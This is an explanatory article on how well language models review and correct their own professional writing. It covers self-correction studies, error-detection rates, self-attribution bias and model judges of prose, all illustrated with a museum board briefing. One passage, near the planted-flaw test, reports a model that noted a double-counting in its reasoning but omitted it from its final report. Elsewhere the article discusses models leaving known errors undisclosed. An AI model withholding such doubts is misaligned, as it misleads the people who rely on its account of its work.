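# Reviewing AI-generated professional work: what a model can detect in its own output and what the user must check

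## How a model reviews its own text

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft a lot of professional writing, including reports, briefs, analyses and edited versions of other people's work. Many people who receive such a draft then ask the model to check its work. The model replies with a list of corrections, a cleaner version, or an assurance that everything is in order. The value of that reply depends mostly on the kind of defect in the draft and the information the model had when it checked.

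In *self-review*, a model rereads and judges text it wrote. In *self-correction*, the model then changes that text without any new outside information (researchers usually call this "intrinsic self-correction"). An *outside check* uses something that isn't in the draft, such as a source, a calculation, or a person's knowledge.

In a hypothetical example, a museum's board must decide whether to open a second site, and a staff member has asked a model for a ten-page briefing. The briefing contains 40 checkable claims, including 12 citations and 5 quotations. It also gives one estimate of annual visitors and opens with an executive summary that the model has since rewritten. Before sending the briefing to the board, the staff member types "check your work".

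### What the request sets off

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to what its training makes likely given the conversation so far. When the user asks for a check, the model repeats this process, with the briefing and the one-sentence request now part of the conversation. The request doesn't start a separate checking program or retrieve the 12 sources. If the assistant opens one of the sources or runs the visitor arithmetic through a calculator, the review becomes an outside check because it draws on new information. Otherwise, the model generates the sentence "I have verified the citations" the same way it generated the citations.

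In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer at the first attempt. One answer is that checking can be easier than writing. When the model wrote page 2 of the briefing, page 9 did not exist yet, so it could not check for a contradiction between them until both were written. But the request to review also becomes part of the prompt, and Huang and colleagues suggest that it can pull the model away from an answer that was already the best it had. An instruction to find problems also implies that there are some.

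### The argument of 2023 and 2024

Early hopes for self-review came from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). A model wrote a draft, gave feedback on it and revised it, repeating the feedback and revision for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but the gains were very uneven. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its accuracy on school maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The feedback shows why maths accuracy hardly moved, as ChatGPT commented that everything looked good in 94% of the maths cases.

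Huang and colleagues tested reasoning tasks of this kind and found that self-correction made the answers worse. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. The researchers also traced some earlier successes to the way the experiments were designed. Some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Others had started with a poor prompt. One *Self-Refine* task asked for text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt and 75.1% after a round of self-correction. For the museum, this means that whatever the staff member would ask for in the check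 should go in the original request. Huang and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning and said that style and safety might be different.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no study showing that a model could correct itself in general tasks from its own prompted feedback alone. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, with large-scale training for the purpose, or on tasks where checking an answer is far easier than producing it, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. The main obstacle was producing good feedback, since models could usually act on it once they had it.

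These findings come from older models, mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, and the claim that models can't correct themselves is too strong in 2026. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the results. But Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran 29 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and found that always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on school maths. Whether a second pass helps seems to depend on the model, the task and the wording of the request, so an average over all three is of little use to the museum.

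### Five things that have to go right

For a review to improve the briefing, the model has to notice that something is wrong, locate it, fix it without introducing new errors, stop revising at the right point, and tell the user what remains doubtful. A model can do some of these and fail at others.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) found that models were poor at noticing and locating mistakes. Models were given 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and asked for the first faulty step, if there was one. GPT-4 did best, at 52.87%. Annotators without special expertise agreed with each other almost perfectly on the four tasks that people marked, so the errors were not obscure. When a model was told where the mistake was, it could usually correct it. Prompting the model to examine every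 step separately involved a trade-off, because it made the model more likely to find fault with solutions that had no errors.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separated the steps further, measuring how often models detected their errors and how often they fixed them. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong maths answers as wrong, but when Li asked it to check and fix them, it got 43 right. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of 168 and fixed 45. Haiku was probably solving the problems again and sometimes reaching the right answer without identifying the fault. Both models did worse when they worked from their own guess at the faulty step, which fits Tyen's result that a true location helps and a bad guess misleads. These are small, old models tested on school maths. Li gave them only wrong answers, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100% on detection.

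That gap matters because repair can do harm. Zhang counts both directions, with what amount to a *fix rate*, the share of wrong items that a review puts right, and a *spoil rate*, the share of right items that it makes wrong. The effect on accuracy is then

net change = (share wrong × fix rate) − (share right × spoil rate).

Suppose 36 of the briefing's 40 claims are right and 4 are wrong. In Zhang's BoolQ test, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. At those rates, a second pass over the briefing would fix 1.4 claims on average and spoil 1.9. With nine right claims for every wrong one, the fix rate has to be more than nine times the spoil rate for the pass to fix more claims than it spoils. The better the draft, the higher that ratio has to be. The BoolQ rates only illustrate the arithmetic, because yes/no questions are very different from a museum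 briefing. More forceful requests don't seem to help either. When Zhang compared five wordings of the request on BoolQ, the more forceful ones spoiled more answers than they fixed, and the neutral one did the least damage.

A model may fail to correct an error even when the criticism it receives is accurate. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites earlier work by Jiang and colleagues in which models kept giving wrong answers despite targeted critiques that drew on the correct answers.

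A repair loop keeps rewriting the same text, as *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) points out, so a later round can damage what an earlier round left sound, and earlier versions are worth keeping. For *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.5 repeatedly refine the abstracts of machine-learning papers. Most of the edits came in the first few rounds, after which the text settled. The researchers interpret the settled text as wording the model prefers, but that wording isn't necessarily correct, and a briefing can stop changing while it still contains a wrong date. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accuracy plateaus after one or two rounds, and that open-ended answers drift in meaning as revisions accumulate, with more right answers turning wrong. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liangming Pan, a researcher at the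 University of Arizona, told Communications of the ACM that a model's bias towards its own output also gets stronger with each round. On this evidence, asking a model to check its text a fifth time is mostly wasted effort and may make the text worse.

### When the reply doesn't mention a problem

If one of the 12 citations is wrong and the model's review doesn't mention it, the model may have failed to detect the problem. Or its computation may have contained some trace of the problem that never reached the reply. That would be a failure of *disclosure*, which means telling the user about a defect or doubt. The staff member can't tell from the reply which failure occurred.

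Models of similar ability can differ widely in how often they admit failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 times by the same procedure on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 versions were about equally capable, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures that they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Some of the remaining failures ended without comment, and in others the model presented a wrong answer as correct. In most cases the text reached a point where an admission could have begun, and the versions differed in what came next.

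When a model did not admit an error, the researchers could not tell whether it had missed the error or had recognised it and left it out. Inserting a message that the attempt had failed did not make admissions more consistent, but supplying the opening words of a report had a larger effect. The museum's staff member might therefore do better to ask for a section headed "Doubtful points" than to ask whether there are any doubts, though this is a guess based on small models solving puzzles. The spread in admissions persisted in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but those versions also varied more in their ability to solve the puzzles.

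*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that a model's internal activity can identify the right answer while its output gives a wrong one. This would mean that in at least some cases where a model doesn't flag an error, it has internal information that could identify it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, dispute how far this goes. In their analysis, the internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something from training, so a falsehood based on a strong learned association produces signals much like those of a fact. If they are right, some errors leave no internal sign of doubt, and more insistent questioning won't produce one. A model may also miss errors because of a *blind spot*, measured by Tsui (2025) in *Self-Correction Bench*, in which it leaves an error alone in its own output but corrects it when it appears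 as someone else's.

### What it takes to see the defect

Some defects are visible in the draft alone, or in the draft together with the instructions. For example, the briefing might give two opening dates, run to eleven pages when the user asked for ten, or include a cost table that doesn't add up. Self-review is most likely to work on these defects, because everything it needs is already in the conversation. The clearest evidence comes from Stav and colleagues' tests on logic puzzles, where an answer can be checked against a list of explicit conditions. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these puzzles from 75.6% to 93.6% and turned no right answers wrong. On a set of harder multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 13.25% of all its answers from right to wrong (38% of those it had initially got right), and its accuracy fell slightly overall.

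A model needs an outside source to detect a false citation, a misquotation, or an attendance figure that belongs to a different museum. Models sometimes invent citations outright, and a sentence with any of these errors may still be well written and consistent with the rest of the briefing. In a self-review, the model can only compare the claim with what it retains from training, which is where the claim probably came from. If the staff member pastes the source into the conversation, the model can check the claim against it. Kamoi and colleagues fairly point out that an assistant able to use search tools during the check could have used them while drafting.

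Other defects depend on the user's purpose and taste. The rewritten executive summary might be accurate and correctly punctuated but duller than the version it replaced. Or it might open with construction costs when the board mainly wants to know whether the neighbourhood supports the plan. Models can improve prose by some general standard, and the big gains in *Self-Refine* were on tasks of roughly this sort. But Communications of the ACM describes follow-up work by Pan's group in which revision often improved the wording without improving the answer, and models sometimes favoured text that resembled their own style. Stav and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a word-association game with no single correct answer. It replaced its first idea in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. They did not test long-form writing. The staff member can put part of the purpose into an instruction,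 for instance that the board has ten minutes and includes no architects. The model can then check the summary against that instruction, but a reader still has to judge whether the opening paragraph is dull.

The visitor estimate can go wrong in all of these ways. A multiplication error is visible in the draft, but checking the attendance figures requires a source, and only the board knows how precise the estimate must be for a vote.

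## Asking the model to find errors in its own draft

Suppose page 3 of the museum's briefing gives last year's attendance as 96,000, while the monthly figures beneath it add up to 90,000. The page contains everything needed to spot the mismatch, but whether the model points it out depends partly on whether the page is in a message from the user or in the model's own earlier reply.

### The blind spot

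A chat assistant receives a conversation as one long text, with hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Tsui used those markers to place the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrected the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it knew enough to fix both.

Tsui used three sets of errors. The easiest had 286 trivial questions with an obviously wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Another had 1,313 school maths problems, with a reasoning mistake that GPT-4.1 had planted in each worked solution. The hardest had 448 solutions containing genuine mistakes by language models. For each model, Tsui then calculated

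blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 open-weight models was 64.5%, and larger models were not clearly better. All 14 were non-reasoning models, which answer without first writing out their working. The blind spot was 52.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for its Claude Sonnet 4.

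Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to models learning to answer from polished examples. In five common training sets of polished examples, the median example had no words like "wait", "however" or "hold on", whereas in two sets written by reasoning models the medians were 30 and 170. When Tsui retrained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples rich in self-correction, its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Tsui also found, in two small models, a pattern of internal activity that tracks whose turn a piece of text belongs to. Shifting that pattern towards "user" made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly moved the pattern, so it probably works in some other way.

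A museum employee can't easily use the trick, because the word has to go into the model's reply straight after the error. More seriously, the 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of these errors that the models were capable of correcting.

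### Replications and reasoning models

In the closest replication from 2026, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues planted a wrong claim in a model's working, kept the cases where the model carried on without correcting it, and then asked for an audit. In some runs they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. A correction counted only if the model named the claim and rejected it. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 cases in each, repeating the claim in at least one of these ways raised the correction rate significantly. On one set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B corrected none of the wrong claims when they appeared only in its own working, and 93.3% when they were repeated as a user's message.

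Chen and colleagues tested whether repetition alone was drawing attention to the claim, but repeating it inside the model's own working barely helped. The labels also did little to make final answers more accurate, because the models had often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. Someone checking a briefing still needs that step mentioned, since a wrong subtotal stays in the document until somebody points it out. The method also has a practical limitation, because the researchers already knew which claim was wrong.

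Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do much better on this kind of test. In Tsui's experiments, they corrected their own errors about as often as a user's, and a few did slightly better with their own. Qwen3-14B recovered from errors in its own reply 11.7% of the time with its thinking mode off and 84.3% with it on. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 caught every planted claim in a small check, whatever the label, but another reasoning model, Qwen3-30B, still gained 30 percentage points from the memory label. If an assistant offers a reasoning mode, it is worth using for a review.

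A reasoning model can reach the right answer without correcting the errors in its draft. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when an error was planted in R1 models' working on school maths problems, they reached the right final answer but left the error standing in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6%, while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7% of cases on the same problems. An error left in a board briefing matters even if the conclusion is right, because the board reads the whole document.

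### Judging in the same conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how models rate their own finished work, which is a different task from finding errors in it. The models produced work, mostly code and actions taken with software tools, and then scored it for correctness or risk. They gave the score in the same reply, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the work appeared in the user's message.

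All ten models scored work more favourably when it was in their own turn, though not in every setting. When models scored code fixes in a new conversation, a fix that worked outscored one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they scored the fixes in response to a follow-up question, and to 89% when they did so in the same reply as the fix. Scores rose more for bad fixes than for good ones, which makes errors harder to catch. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when it was in the model's own turn.

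Scores for the code typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself as the author, named another model or gave no author. The bias came from where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written it. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias, so the good results of reasoning models on Tsui's test don't show that reasoning removes it. Khullar and colleagues also found the bias in judgments of essays, but it was modest and inconsistent in open-ended question answering.

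*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 could find errors planted in its own work. The model produced ten technical tutorials, ten presentation scripts and ten pieces of code, and five errors were planted in each. In a fresh session, given only the text, it found 27.1% of the errors. A single review in the original conversation found 28.3%, and a second review there found 22.7%, with more false alarms. The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session outperformed every alternative. Song later found that the records of one run couldn't be verified, removed that run, and withdrew the claim of an advantage over a single self-review. The advantage over a second review in the same conversation remained.

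The evidence for using a fresh session comes mostly from Khullar's code and tool-use results, and the gain for prose may be small. It's still worth doing because it takes only a minute. It won't make the model a thorough proofreader, since roughly seven in ten of Song's errors went unnoticed whether or not the session was fresh. In a fresh session, the model caught about half of the false facts and 37% of the internal contradictions, but only 19% of the omissions and 13% of the problems that depended on how the text would be used. Song matched findings to errors automatically, by location and keywords, so some correct findings may have gone uncounted. A user who wants a detection rate for their own documents can plant a few errors before the review (a seeded-error test).

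### What another pass adds

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing its previous answer helps a model, by comparing revision with answering again from scratch (*Reflection or Re-Generation?*). On 709 multiple-choice questions about maths reasoning, four of five models did about equally well either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when it revised (80.9% against 82.9%). When the task was to judge a film review's rating out of ten, revision moved all five models' answers further from the true rating. Newer models followed the same pattern on the maths questions, with GPT-5.2 falling from 84.2% to 83.1% on its second pass. Human crowdworkers given the same instructions improved from 83% to 88%.

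The paper's claim that revision never produced a significant gain over a fresh answer is too strong. Its results table has one exception, a small rise from 53.0% to 54.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events.

Tao and colleagues express the value of a pass in bits. They run each question ten times before and after revision, and on the multiple-choice questions

gain = log₂(share of runs that are right after ÷ share that are right before).

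Going from five correct runs in ten to ten in ten is a gain of one bit, and no change is a gain of zero. The measure is accuracy on another scale, as they acknowledge. They explain gains near zero by saying that a model's own answer contains no information the model didn't already have. This seems too broad as a general rule. The wording of a maths problem already determines its answer, so a model that gets it wrong lacks computation rather than information, and a second pass provides more computation. A second pass helped with the logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues used, where answers are easy to check. When answers can't be checked that easily, a revision seems to be little more than another attempt.

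If another attempt is all that a revision offers, then it might help to bring in other attempts. Tao and colleagues ran up to five passes on the maths questions with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and compared three arrangements:

- **The same model revising its own last answer.** Gains levelled off immediately.
- **The same model revising after it saw fresh samples**, meaning independent answers that it had produced to the same question. The first pass sometimes made a larger difference, but results varied a lot and later passes added nothing.
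- **A model revising after it saw another model's answer.** The first pass helped if the other model was stronger. When the researchers swapped the two, the gain disappeared.

The two models made different mistakes on about 30% of the questions, so they could have learned from each other, but repeated revision didn't use these differences. On film ratings, models nearly always made each other's answers worse. A second assistant is therefore a sensible reviewer if it is better at the task than the one that wrote the draft. On this evidence, being different isn't enough, although multiple-choice questions may understate the value of a model that knows a fact the other lacks.

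Li reports a large benefit from repetition, with Claude 3 Haiku eventually correcting 60.8% of its wrong maths answers. But the test included only wrong answers, so it couldn't show whether extra attempts also make right answers wrong. Most of a museum briefing is already right, so extra attempts could introduce errors.

### When a review does more harm than good

Suppose 38 of the briefing's 40 claims are right, and the model's review has a fix rate of 50% and a spoil rate of 5%. On average, the review fixes 1 of the 2 wrong claims and spoils 1.9 of the 38 right ones, so the briefing ends up with 2.9 wrong claims instead of 2.

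Setting the net change to zero gives the break-even point. If *w* is the share of claims that are wrong, *f* the fix rate and *s* the spoil rate, then

*w* × *f* = (1 − *w*) × *s*, which gives *w* = *s* ÷ (*f* + *s*).

The review fixes more claims than it spoils only if more than 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9.1%, of the claims are wrong, which means at least 4 of the 40. With 2 wrong claims and the same fix rate, the spoil rate would have to be below 2.6% for the review to reduce errors.

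Measured rates vary greatly. Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and both rates can be calculated from those counts. The table applies some of these rates to a briefing in which 2 of 40 claims are wrong.

| Source of the rates | Fix rate | Spoil rate | Break-even share wrong | Wrong claims after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50% | 5% | 9.1% | 2.9 |
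| DeepSeek V3.1, logic puzzles | 68.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, hard multiple-choice reasoning | 25.0% | 3.5% | 12.2% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level multiple choice | 16.0% | 27.3% | 63.0% | 12.0 |

The last row probably overstates the risk for a briefing. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only about a third of those expert questions right at first, and some of its right answers were presumably lucky guesses that a second look could easily overturn. Most of the right claims in a briefing should be harder to overturn. The Gemini 3 Pro row is more instructive. Self-correction slightly raised that model's accuracy in the experiment because 16% of its first answers were wrong. The same rates would make the museum's briefing less accurate, because only 5% of its claims are wrong.

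A better draft may also lower the fix rate. The strongest model in Li's tests, from DeepSeek, got 94% of its maths problems right. It corrected only 16.7% of its errors, a smaller share than GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku did. A plausible reason is that the errors a strong model still makes are the hardest for it to detect. With a fix rate of 16.7% and a spoil rate of 5%, the break-even share rises to 23%.

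All of this assumes that the model edits the text directly. If it lists its proposed changes instead, and the staff member accepts the good one and rejects four in five of the bad ones, the briefing gains 1 repair and only 0.38 of a new error, leaving 1.38 wrong claims. The effective spoil rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the break-even share falls to about 2%. However, somebody has to check roughly three proposals to find the one worth accepting. Song's fresh-session reviews had a similar mix, with an average of 4.5 findings per item, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real problems that nobody had planted.

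### The planted-flaw test

The most encouraging evidence for current models is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). Anthropic asked the model to analyse a dataset using a small code base. Either the data had a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code mishandled the data, for example by turning broken measurements into zeros. Opus 5 and two earlier Anthropic models identified the problems in every case. The test is harder than an ordinary review in one respect, because the model was asked to analyse the data and had to raise the problem unprompted.

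The test is easier in other ways. Anthropic describes the errors as obvious, and they were already in the data and analysis code given to the model, so neither the blind spot nor self-attribution bias should have affected the result. A perfect score also can't show how much harder to spot an error must be before the model starts to miss it. The result makes it reasonable to expect Opus 5 to notice that a visitor spreadsheet has three empty months, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model would notice that a sentence it wrote overstates what the spreadsheet shows.

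The same document includes a case where a model identified a problem in its reasoning but left it out of its report. In an expense-auditing task, an earlier training version of Opus 5 wrote that one receipt fell under two overlapping rules, and that it would include both charges and note the overlap. Its final report gave the double-counted total but didn't mention the overlap.

### How to ask

The museum's staff member should open a new conversation, paste in the briefing and ask for findings. They need to include the original instructions, such as the ten-page limit, only if the model is checking whether the draft followed them. In Song's experiment, fresh reviewers who also saw the original request found somewhat fewer errors than those who didn't (21.8% against 27.1%), though the difference in overall performance wasn't statistically significant.

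Leaving out who wrote the draft is harmless, but on Khullar and colleagues' evidence it won't achieve much by itself. Tao and colleagues' prompts described the earlier answer as another annotator's, and revision still added nothing. It is more important not to vouch for the text. By default, the models that Chen and colleagues tested almost never adopted a false claim that came from outside, but one of them did so 70% of the time when told to treat the claim as true and not to verify it. A remark like "finance has already approved these numbers" could have a similar effect on a review.

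Each request should cover one kind of defect. For the figures it might read:

> This is a briefing for a museum board. List every inconsistency between two figures or dates, including totals that don't match their parts. Quote both passages and give the page numbers. Don't rewrite anything. If you find no inconsistencies, say so.

Separate requests can then cover claims that go beyond their evidence, requirements the draft hasn't met, and terms that change meaning between pages. Style needs different treatment because a model's judgments about prose have their own problems. None of the experiments described here compared narrow requests with a general one, so this advice is partly judgment, but it fits Chen and colleagues' results. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors cut one model's rate of naming the planted error from 16.7% to 3.3%, and a warning about its arithmetic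 cut it to zero. The researchers think general suspicion spreads the model's attention over everything it wrote. Small changes in wording also affect the rate. Five versions of much the same audit request produced rates from 10.0% to 33.3%, though with only 30 cases each, some of that spread is probably chance.

Asking for quotations makes the model identify a particular passage, which the staff member can look up in seconds. Telling the model that it may report no errors offsets the hint that there must be some. Tao and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they replaced a request to agree or disagree with an instruction to revise only after identifying a specific error. The models changed far fewer film ratings and did less damage, though still some.

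"Are you sure?" expresses doubt without saying what is doubtful, and a model can respond by abandoning a right answer. The evidence against this exact question is indirect, but general warnings did badly in Chen and colleagues' tests, and forceful wordings did badly in Zhang's. If the attendance figure looks wrong, "Do the monthly figures on page 3 add up to 96,000?" is a better question because the model can answer it by adding them.

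After going through the list, the staff member can ask the model to make only the accepted changes. It helps to tell the model which passages are right as well as which are wrong. When Tao and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, the models kept 97% to 99.9% of the right answers. They corrected only 17% to 41% of the wrong ones, while a random guess among the remaining options would have corrected 33%. The staff member should therefore supply the correct figure for a wrong claim if they have it.

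## Judging whether a rewrite made the prose better or worse

If the model reports that two attendance figures disagree, the staff member can add up the months and see whether it is right. No calculation settles whether a new opening paragraph reads better than the old one. Suppose the staff member wrote the first paragraph of the museum's summary by hand:

> We are asking the board to spend our whole building reserve, £1.4 million, on repairs to the old ropeworks. The roof leaks, and the repairs must be done before we can move any cases in. Of the 212 Harbour Street residents who answered our survey, 161 said they would visit a second site, and the primary school has already asked which day we could take classes.

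They ask the model to improve it, and the model returns this:

> The proposed second site has strong community support. Of the 212 survey respondents, 76% said they were interested in visiting, and a local primary school has already asked about class visits. However, the former ropeworks needs £1.4 million in essential repairs before it can open, equal to the museum's entire building reserve. The board must now consider whether to commit the money.

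A copy-editor would find nothing to correct in the rewrite, and its figures match the original. ("Expressing interest" is weaker than saying they would visit, but that is a change of meaning and needs its own check.) The prose is worse, though. The rewrite cuts the blunt four-word opening, which was the sentence a trustee was most likely to remember. It also cuts the rain and the display cases, leaving the reader nothing to picture. Finally, it replaces the closing request for money with a statement that the board has something to consider.

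### Why the rewriter is a poor judge of the rewrite

The training that shaped a model's rewrite also shapes its verdict on the two versions. If the model has learned that board papers contain phrases like "enjoys strong community support", it is likely to use the phrase in its rewrite and then to favour the rewrite for it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. "Harbour Street wants us" is valuable largely because it is an unlikely sentence in a board paper. Asking for the verdict in the same conversation as the rewrite may also add some self-attribution bias.

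The model also lacks much of the information the judgment depends on. Perhaps the staff member opened with the neighbourhood because two trustees said at the last meeting that nobody there wanted a museum. The paragraph doesn't mention this, so a model has no reason to keep that opening. Even if the staff member explains it in the request, the model can only guess how the trustees will react.

### Model judges and expert writing

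*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on writing by experts. The researchers removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, from each of a set of well-regarded computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write replacements of about the same length. Asked simply which section was better, with each pair shown in both orders, the two models preferred the model-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the sections were judged against a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) that GPT-5.6 had written for each missing section, the model's version won every time.

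The early rubrics help explain this. They were long checklists of the claims, methods and results a section should mention, so they rewarded "mini-papers", Li and colleagues' term for sections that restate the whole paper. The human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

The researchers then had another model revise the rubric-writing instructions seven times, each time trying to raise the human-written section's score relative to the model-written one's. On papers not used in this process, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human-written sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for model-written ones. The new criteria rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

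The fitting process selected rubrics that prefer human writing, so it is no surprise that they do. The study assumes that the published sections are better, and no readers compared them with the models' versions. There is some sign that the rubrics measure more than human authorship, because the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for papers rated as well written and 0.37 for papers rated as badly written. The most important finding for the museum is that model judges gave opposite verdicts on the same kind of text when the criteria changed, and this holds whatever the rubrics measure. Someone who asks a model "which is better?" lets the model choose the criteria.

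Li and colleagues found that, without a length limit, models wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, and the extra length tended to raise their scores. A rewrite should therefore be about as long as the original before anybody compares them. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to satisfy the first set of fitted rubrics. Its score on those rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10, but its score on a second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. This suggests that a rewrite can improve on every listed criterion while getting worse in ways the list doesn't cover.

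For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers who had written papers about AI and showed them pairs of unlabelled literature reviews on topics they knew. Across roughly 3,000 judgments, AI systems won 208 of the 904 comparisons with human drafts that produced a winner, or 23%. Zhao and colleagues converted the results into chess-style ratings, where a bigger gap means more frequent wins. For overall usefulness, the experts ranked the human drafts first at 1,669 and GPT-5.2 second at 1,449. When the model Qwen3-235B judged 500 of the comparisons, GPT-5.2 came first at 2,490 and the human drafts came eighth of ten at 310.

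That judge ranked the nine AI systems in the same order as the experts, except that it swapped two pairs of neighbours. It could evidently tell strong model writing from weak, and its large error was on the human drafts. On this evidence, a model judge may be reasonably good at choosing the better of two model drafts but bad at judging whether a model has improved a paragraph that a person wrote.

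The experts were rating literature reviews for usefulness, which includes coverage and citations, so the result isn't about prose alone. The judge was also a 2025 model working from a minimal prompt, although Zhao and colleagues report that judges built on GPT, Claude and Llama models had the same weakness. When they gave the judge a few similar comparisons that experts had already decided, along with points from expert drafts, its rank correlation with the experts on overall usefulness rose from 0.467 to 0.792 (1 would be perfect agreement). In both studies, the judge came closer to the experts' judgments when given expert writing as the standard. The museum could try a simple version of this by pasting in two earlier summaries that the board liked, though nobody has tested that.

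### Defensive writing

The staff member might instead ask for a paragraph that will stand up to a sceptical trustee. A typical result would be:

> In the survey, 161 of 212 respondents said they would visit a second site, which suggests there may be local interest, although saying so does not establish that they will come. The primary school has also asked about class visits, but one enquiry does not show that other schools are interested. The former ropeworks would need about £1.4 million of repairs, equal to the whole building reserve. The board may wish to weigh these points before deciding whether to commit the funds.

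A trustee reading this version would no longer learn that the staff member believes the neighbourhood wants the museum and the board should spend the money. It is also harder to read, because it pairs each piece of good news with a reason to doubt it. The first reason is fair, since people often don't do what they tell a survey, but the second answers a claim that nobody made.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines defensive writing as narrowing or questioning a claim without support in the material the writer was given. In the study, 12 models rewrote 77 paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers that appeared before ChatGPT, and another model counted the unsupported qualifications. None of the 12 models added any when asked only to polish the paragraph. When asked to make it hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 1.30 unsupported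 qualifications per 100 words in paragraphs that analysed results, compared with 0.04 in the originals. The Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none in response to that request, though Claude Opus 5.5 added some when the prompt mentioned the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise.

Models also add qualifications when the request doesn't mention a reviewer. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many as they did for the peer-review request, and GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many. Checking the claims and improving the style are therefore better requested separately. A combined request such as "Check the claims and improve the style" will probably produce qualifications whether or not the paragraph needs them.

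Two PhD students compared 60 of the added qualifications with the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Deleting every addition would therefore remove some warranted qualifications along with the redundant ones.

As reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored GPT-6 Astra's versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns 1.22 points higher out of ten, on average, than versions it had only polished. Liao and colleagues then had a different model, Grok 4.7, delete the qualifications and change nothing else. Across 144 pairs from four writers, the overall score fell by 0.82 points. It fell more where Grok had deleted more words, so lost content may account for part of the drop.

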